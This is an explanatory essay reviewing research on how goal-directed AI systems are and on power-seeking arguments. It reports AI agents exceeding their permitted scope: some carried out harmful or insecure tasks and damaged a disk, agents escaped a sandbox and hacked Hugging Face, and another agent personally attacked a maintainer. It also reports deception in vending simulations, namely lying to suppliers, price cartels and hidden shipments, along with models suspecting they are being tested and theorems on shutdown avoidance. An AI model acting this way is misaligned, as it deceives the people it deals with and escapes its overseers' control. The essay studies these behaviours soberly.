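MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. For the prediction they use the exponential rule described earlier, which makes better options more likely but not certain. The strength of this tendency, β, takes whatever value fits the behaviour best. For a single decision among k actions, the score is

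score = E[log P(action)] − log(1/k)

Here P(action) is the probability that the best-fitting rule assigns to the system's action, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

In one example, a mouse can run left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting rule gives that action the same probability. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability of the mouse's actions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50 under this rule and log ½ = −0.69 under random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

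The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested perfect agents on a small map and found that their scores fell as the area they had to reach grew. Many different policies reach a large area, so reaching it is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing that goal. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, as the brick would. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing utility functions that depend on results, such as where the mouse ends up.

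A score of 0.19 doesn't show why the mouse missed the cheese. The mouse might have a blocked nose and always follow the smell, but get the direction wrong one time in five. It would get the same score if it could smell perfectly well but turned away one time in five.

Everitt and colleagues separate these cases by measuring the agent's abilities first:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

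In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. In a separate test, the same model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then adds errors like the ones in that test to the blocks' true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. This predicts the tower the model could build if it measured as carefully as it can.

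Suppose two models produce these results:

| | Random tower | Tower with full use of abilities | Actual tower | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.0 cm | 17.2 cm | 16.1 cm | 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5 |
| Model B | 15.0 cm | 15.8 cm | 15.8 cm | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |

Model A builds the taller tower but uses only half of its advantage over chance, while Model B uses all of its smaller one.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer readings per block during a building task than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several readings, and started building anyway. On a task with known heights, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored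 very high on goal-directedness, because they made similar mistakes when they only had to build.

Another reading would have helped the models build a better tower. They knew this and were able to take one, so neither ignorance nor inability explains why they stopped. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would discourage every reading. The same discouragement in each task could explain the difference between the tasks if the models put less weight on accuracy when building, but the experiment didn't test that. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

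The method assumes that models try harder on small subtasks than on the larger task. If a model doesn't use its full ability on the subtasks either, the method will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is one reason to take the scores seriously. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

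### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind reveals an objective property of the agent. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can keep adding detail to the description of its goal, and we can't tell from its behaviour in one maze how much detail is right.

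The result can also depend on how we model the situation. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. Running at random then reaches the black hole as well as running in any other way, so we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it is pursuing the black hole. The calculations become much harder with two mice that react to each other, and the known methods need time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

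They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. They do not object to using such scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings. They also accept that Everitt and colleagues' method might, in theory, avoid some of the problems, because it accounts for what an agent can do.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that an agent has exactly the goal in question. It matters less if we only want to know whether the agent uses its opportunities to bring about an outcome we have specified, such as a tall tower. Even then, the score depends on both the agent and the outcome. The models that stopped measuring early, for example, might score close to 1 for the goal of finishing in few steps.

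### Looking for goals inside a network

Another approach is to look for goals inside a network. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this works either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so there may be no consistent pattern in the weights that identifies a goal. Researchers have had more success with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

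In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a network that others had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese if it was close to the point where the two routes parted, and straight-line distance mattered as well as path length. Straight-line distance would not matter to an agent that weighed cheese against the effort of reaching it, since cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away.

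The researchers found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that tracked where the cheese was. By editing these channels, they could partly redirect the mouse to places they chose, which shows that the network used this information to decide where to go. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context, much as shard theory would predict. We could write a single utility function that weighted straight-line distance, but the training reward depended only on reaching the cheese.

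Later studies, such as the Sokoban study described earlier, have looked for plans and maps as well as goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a language model, gpt-oss-20b, in altered environments and looks for internal maps in it. The model reads a complete map as text and walks to a goal square one move at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger maps and on maps with more walls. Rotating a map, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

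The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. On maps with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same maps without a key.

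The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in video games. A small, fixed value for keys could explain why it preferred one of two equal routes. To test this, an experimenter could place the key so that fetching it takes one extra step, then two, then three, and see whether the model stops fetching it at the same number of extra steps on different maps.

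To find out how the model represented its surroundings, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The network identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, though it often missed walls. An average of 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map.

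Some of these matches must be coincidences, because on open ground two of the four directions are often equally good. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% correct, compared with 82.5%). Unlike the maze network, this model was hard to redirect. Editing its activations changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, at particular points in the text. The activations contain information about the map, but the experiment doesn't establish how the model uses it.

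### Pressing on regardless

The block-building models did too little, but computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing, often do too much. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on a simulated computer, using 90 tasks that an agent should have questioned, refused or abandoned. They call the tendency to continue anyway "blind goal-directedness".

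| Kind of task | Example | Agent intended to press on | Agent carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | Post the contents of a file, which turns out to contain a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | Run "the script" that tidies a folder, when there are two and one deletes everything | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
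| Average | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Another language model judged the runs and agreed with human judges about 94% of the time on a sample of 48. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intending to continue, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5%. Two small models rarely completed the harmful actions but intended them as often as most of the larger models did, so they were less dangerous mainly because they were less capable.

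These rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. An instruction to consider safety and feasibility, and to reflect before each step, lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. Some agents still went ahead after recognising the problem. With a similar instruction, o4-mini noted that giving everyone full access was insecure and that a safer setting existed, then applied the insecure one.

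Persisting with a given task is different from seeking every opportunity to bring about an outcome. A heating controller that keeps running a broken heater all night is persisting, and it could be following a fixed rule. A controller that takes over the building's power supply to raise the chance of a warm room by a few percentage points is seeking further opportunities, which requires looking beyond the method it was given.

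In the task with the confidential files, an agent that maximised the files' security would refuse to open them to everyone. The agents that complied used the requested method even though it defeated the stated purpose. Their behaviour fits a tendency to follow instructions literally better than it fits maximising the outcome the user wanted.

One of the impossible tasks produced behaviour closer to maximising. Shayegani and colleagues asked agents to reserve 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, on a disk that held 54. When the ordinary settings window didn't allow it, some agents turned to powerful system commands and sometimes damaged the disk so badly that the computer no longer started. But these agents were still trying to complete an unfinished task. A test for maximising would begin after the agent had completed its task, as with the enchanted broom and its full cauldron,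 and offer it a drastic way to make success slightly more certain.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when nobody gives them a goal. They compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. Players chose which of six potions to make on each turn and had to discover the recipes by trial and error. People gradually explored and learned different recipes, although nobody had told them that a test on all the potions would follow. Most models either kept making one potion they had mastered or performed poorly.

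The models that repeated one potion did little to find new goals, but they may still have been maximising something. Repeating a known recipe is the best way to make as many successful potions as possible. The people, who kept trying unfamiliar recipes and failing, would look less like maximisers by that standard.

### Consistent mistakes and varied ones

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the usual fear of a misaligned superhuman AI assumes it will be "supercoherent", pursuing one wrong goal consistently. He expected more intelligent systems to be more of a "hot mess", with inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour, and gave people as an example. His post cites Grace, who has a similar doubt about maximisers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), on which Sohl-Dickstein is senior author, presents a way to measure this incoherence.

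They let a model attempt the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results around their own average. Suppose a heating controller that should keep a room at 20 degrees produces 21 degrees on half the nights and 25 on the other half. The average is 23, so the squared bias is 3² = 9. Each night's temperature is 2 degrees from that average, so the variance is 2² = 4. The total error is 9 + 4 = 13, and error-incoherence, the share of that total due to variance, is 4/13, or about 31%. A controller that produced 23 degrees every night would score 0%, and one that alternated between 17 and 23 would score 100%.

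Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on programming tasks, and on questions about AI safety. Not every model took every test, but each attempted every question it was given at least 30 times. The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

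Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more varied. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it much more. If squared bias and variance are both 4, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. An agent can't use averaging to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

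Larger Qwen3 models made less varied errors on easy questions and more varied errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not make more varied errors on the hardest ones.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. However, the variance here came from different starting points, since the networks made no random choices. If the starting points are spread evenly around the lowest point, a network that always stops halfway there will have an average final position exactly at that point, so its consistent error will count entirely as variance.

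### The survey

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

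*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the 2023 post, considers the survey neat but the arguments too weak to give the conclusions much support. The survey had few raters, and its ranking may also reflect how much each entity does. An ant does few things, so a simple goal seems to explain its behaviour. A person can work for a charity, gamble and forget a friend's birthday in the same week, but may still be far better than the ant at bringing about any particular outcome.

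### Do varied errors mean there is no stable goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal, more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong objective. That doesn't follow from the measurements alone. For example, a heating controller whose goal is to drive the tenant out might make the room either 5 degrees or 35 each night, with equal probability. The average is 20, which is what the tenant wanted, so the bias is zero and error-incoherence is 100%, even though the controller pursues the same goal every night.

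The reverse inference also fails. A controller that aims for 20 degrees but has a faulty thermometer might heat the room to 23 every night, and that error counts as pure bias. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic similarly distinguished bias from lack of ability from bias from lack of propensity. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. But Everitt and colleagues measure this distinction with their blocks, and it matters here because only bias from lack of propensity suggests a wrong goal.

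*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper shifts between it and the ordinary meaning of the word. The programming tasks show how far apart the two can be. Suppose an agent passes a software test in a fraction p of its attempts, and we count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), and so error-incoherence = p

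Error-incoherence for a single test therefore equals the pass rate. If an agent improves from passing 30% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence triples, although most people would say that its behaviour had become more consistent. An agent can therefore have high error-incoherence and still nearly always do what it should. The link to pass rate doesn't explain the effect of longer attempts, which were about as successful as shorter ones.

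It also helps answer a question one commenter raised under that critique about how agents could be becoming less coherent when the industry is working to keep them coherent over ever longer tasks. Both can happen because error-incoherence is a share of the remaining error. An agent can complete longer tasks and make fewer mistakes while its remaining mistakes become more varied.

Two other replies question what the experiments reveal about the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results would also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the particular models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

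In the same online discussion, Sohl-Dickstein defended the forecast by saying that the link between task length and error-incoherence is extremely robust, so smarter models doing more complex tasks should make more incoherent errors. Hägele and colleagues suggest a reason for the link, which is that random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. But consistent errors accumulate too, and they can do so faster. Suppose that each step adds a random error with a variance of 1, and also a drift of 0.1 in one direction. After n steps the variance is n and the squared bias is (0.1n)²:

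| Steps | Variance | Squared bias | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |

In this example, the small drift is barely noticeable at first but accounts for nearly all the error by the end. If the agent instead corrects half of its deviation at every step, as the homing torpedo did, the variance settles at about 1.3 and the squared bias at 0.04. Which kind of error dominates a very long task therefore depends on how well the agent corrects itself, and can't be determined from results on shorter tasks. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since taken on much longer projects.

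The choice of tasks limits the forecast further. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people intended. They worry that such a gap, where it exists, would account for most of the error as models became more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink. A model trained to satisfy a badly chosen measure might then fail in the same way every time.

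The experiments do provide evidence against exact maximisation. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, which an exact maximiser would do only if it valued both equally. But a system that tends towards higher expected utility, with some randomness, would also vary its answers, as would one that couldn't rank them. Experimenters could test whether an agent has a stable goal that it pursues by varied means, or no stable goal, by blocking the route it took on one attempt and checking whether later attempts still lead to the same result.

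## Observations of AI agents over long tasks and in real incidents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the opportunities an agent would meet. An agent that works for weeks also meets opportunities nobody planned, such as a customer willing to overpay or a gap in a network's security. Its responses to these are better evidence of how far it will go for a goal, though the conditions are much less controlled.

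### A shop that let profits pass

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model found suppliers, set prices, answered customers in the office chat and asked people to restock the fridge. The model was instructed to generate profits and told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but the shop lost money.

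One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The model replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also gave discount codes to people who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave one cube away.

These cases don't all have the same explanation. The model knew about the Irn-Bru offer but may have overlooked the profit because it hadn't looked up the cost. But it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that a staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free, so oversight doesn't explain that case. The model also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, it announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them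 back within days. That reversal looks like a lack of any consistent evaluation, but the model may have lost track of its decision, because the shop's full history was too long to process at once and it relied on notes.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the model gave discounts because it fairly consistently valued pleasing customers over making a profit, which the shop's owners didn't want. This can't explain why it didn't sell the Irn-Bru, since the sale would have both pleased the customer and made money.

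### Later phases of the shop

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The models had a customer database and a web browser for comparing suppliers, and they could always see what each item had cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a rule requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which suggests that many of the earlier losses came from missing information. However, Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

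Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, running on the same underlying model, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Generosity shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits, as we would expect if the models had a stable tendency to please customers. The shop's expansion to New York and London may account for part of the increase in refunds and credits.

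The models took some opportunities too readily. They agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, then cancelled it when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This suggests that they had overlooked the law rather than decided that the deal was worth breaking it. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

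### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of this business, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model $500 and a vending machine for one simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The instructions are more extreme than in the office shop. They tell the model that its primary goal is to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that only the final balance will count. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

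Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how several recent models behaved. The balances are averages from the single-player version.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
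| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives newer figures from November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with $16,484, and Claude Fable 5.2 is twelfth with $9,628.

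Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which would save $350 on an order of 1,000 cans.

Price-fixing appeared as early as February 2026. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and coordinated prices with its competitors, which brought the price of bottled water to $3. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

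Breaking such a deal can be profitable. Suppose water costs $1 a bottle and two machines each sell 20 bottles a day at $3, for a profit of $40 each. If one cuts its price to $2.75 and takes ten of the other's customers, its daily profit rises to 30 × $1.75 = $52.50. A maximiser would also have to consider that the rival might cut its price the next day.

### A growing drive, or obedience?

The models that earned more did not cheat more, which is evidence against a drive for profit that grows with ability. GPT-6 Astra earned 68% more than Opus 5.5 without telling any lies. Misconduct also hasn't grown steadily from one Claude model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive behaviour, though it also earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026)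 described the next model as a step back.

The models pursued profit because their instructions told them to maximise it, but they all had the same instructions, so obedience doesn't explain why they went about it differently. Andon Labs argues that models misbehave if their training environment rewarded misbehaviour, and then rationalise what they do. If so, the goal comes from the instructions, and training largely determines which means a model will use to reach it. An experimenter could test this by asking the same model, in the same simulation, for only a modest, honest profit. The office shop isn't a suitable comparison, because its models, tools and customers were all different.

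Opus 5.5 saw the chance to collude and declined it about thirty times. It might penalise collusion heavily and lying only lightly when it evaluates its options. Or training might have taught it a rule against cartels that doesn't extend to haggling with suppliers. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making collusion more and more profitable, because the model would eventually accept if the penalty were finite but never if the rule were absolute.

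Fable 5.2's earnings were modest for a different reason. 新智元 reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and that customer complaints were test questions. It was partly right, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. Out of caution, it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the low score. Suspicion could also make deceit more likely, since a model that believes a supplier is simulated may conclude that lying to it harms nobody.

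### Agents that stall

GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well at vending, also took part in a 141-hour test in Minecraft. The Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that an explosion destroyed the model's best equipment and the bed where it would reappear after dying. The model then spent several hours doing little but growing potatoes. The company that ran the test wrote that it "appeared defeated".

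Other possible explanations are less human. Food is useful for rebuilding, so the model may have sensibly started with farming but misjudged how much it needed. It may have failed to find a faster way to recover. Or the long record of the game may have changed its behaviour in ways that served no goal. Experimenters could start a new run from the same position, without any record of the explosion. If the model still farmed potatoes for hours, its reaction to the loss couldn't be the cause.

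In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run real businesses to make as much profit as they can. In December 2026, all fifteen businesses on its page were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503, and they had made twelve sales between them. It is too early to judge the businesses, and losses alone can't show whether the agents lacked ability or passed up chances they could have taken.

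### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

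ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, then searched for information they could use to cheat. Nobody had told them about this opportunity. Grace's weak pseudo-agents would not have found it, because they don't look for new routes to an outcome.

The agents' goal of hacking Hugging Face came partly from the test and partly from training. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model did most of the work in the hack. OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to work more closely with other agents, and had given the agents broad hacking assignments. Levine notes that hundreds of agents then adopted the goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

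According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some agents objected on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. A group can therefore do something that most of its members would refuse to do. If each of 20 agents independently refuses 90% of the time, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the group would look far more determined than any single agent in it.

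This kind of behaviour had already recurred across many tasks, although a search for test answers should end when the test does. Engadget reports that OpenAI staff discovered in May that agents were using a shared internal system as a message board and reaching the internet. The company blocked that access, but agents kept finding ways around the controls through June. This could happen without any agent carrying a goal from one task to the next. Copies of the same model could find similar routes when facing similarly hard tasks, and messages from earlier agents could help later ones.

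OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the incident's causes. These agents, like the computer-use agents that showed blind goal-directedness, were still trying to finish a task, so the incident doesn't show what they would do after succeeding.

The evidence about what the agents were trying to do is unusually good. Levine notes that investigators could read transcripts of the agents' reasoning about the hack. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

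### Attacking a maintainer

A maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, as Anthropic recounts in a summary of its research on misconduct by agents. A rejection would normally end the task, but the agent kept trying to get its code accepted.

Incidents like these don't show how often agents go too far. Suppose a model meets 10,000 restrictions, stops at 9,900 of them and works around the other 100. A review of its unintended actions would include only the 100 workarounds, so the model would appear never to stop. Incidents also become public because they are striking or somebody happens to notice them. Anthropic was deliberately looking for misconduct in the simulations that accompany its account of the matplotlib case, so those don't show how often it ordinarily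 occurs either.

### What newer models did

Developers have since reduced this behaviour considerably in tests. OpenAI based an evaluation on the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so a model that stayed inside the boundary usually could not finish. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos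 5.2 in 3.1%. The later models were more capable, but they were not more likely to cross that boundary to finish a task.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, and both voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the vending simulation, the same suspicion accompanied small orders and high costs, so it may also have made the model more cautious in the sandbox. If a model stays within bounds because it suspects a test, it might cross them when it doesn't suspect one. Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion would give some indication of whether suspicion affected the model's behaviour, although a model can suspect a test without saying so.

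Google reports that Gemini 4 Carbon takes 26% fewer actions beyond a task's scope and shows a 29% reduction in what Google calls "under-service", or pursuing a task too little (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*, 2026). Both problems fell, which suggests that training can change which opportunities an agent takes without simply making it more or less determined. If developers could only turn an agent's overall drive up or down, reducing one problem should make the other worse.

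## Which arguments about AI risk need a utility maximiser?

An agent whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more money, more computers and some protection from being switched off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. A well-known argument that advanced AI could take control away from people depends on this thesis, which usually assumes that the agents maximise expected utility.

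### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the argument tends to conflate. The first is that power would help with many different goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore pursue it. The argument also depends on a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, and most people don't want to rule the world.

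The argument that AI systems will seek power relies on utility maximisation to get from the claim that power is useful to a system to the claim that the system will pursue it. If gaining power raises a maximiser's expected utility even slightly, once its downsides are counted, the maximiser will try to gain it. A system that is goal-directed only in the behavioural sense may not, just as the fixed heating rule leaves the window open on a windy night. Thorstad mentions this assumption but doesn't develop the point. His own objection applies to maximisers too, because an agent can want money and still give more weight to other people's welfare.

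Maximisation alone doesn't make a goal-pursuing agent cause a catastrophe either. The heating controller that subtracts 50 points for cutting off the neighbours is a maximiser, and it leaves the power supply alone. The utility function must also be badly wrong for a catastrophe to occur. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm of human disempowerment, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs that harm.

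Suppose an agent counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1 million points and each new factory as a gain of one point. It would leave people in charge as long as taking over added fewer than a million factories. If taking over added 10 million, the agent would do it with the same utility function. If the total value of factories were capped at 1,000 points, the agent would leave people in charge however many it could build.

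Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large in capable systems. In one known case, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But that system was very simple, and he thinks broadly trained models understand people too well to go wrong so badly. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model knew the right answer, but models don't always act on such knowledge. Some of the computer-use agents described earlier recognised that a task was unsafe and did it anyway.

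### Counting the goals that favour power

Several researchers have tried to derive power-seeking mathematically, without assuming any particular goal. Most of their theorems build on work that Alexander Turner, who later studied the maze-solving network, published with colleagues in 2021. The agent in this work moves between finitely many states, receives a reward that depends on its current state, and follows an optimal policy for its reward function. The power of a state s is

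Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the best policy collects from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward in s. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is between 0 and 1. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If s leads to only one final state, where the agent stays forever, the power of s is 0.5, the average reward there. If the agent can choose among three such states, the power of s is 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

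The theorems work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything another branch offers, and more besides. Then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. For example, if Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple, there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Surviving is best in four of the six.

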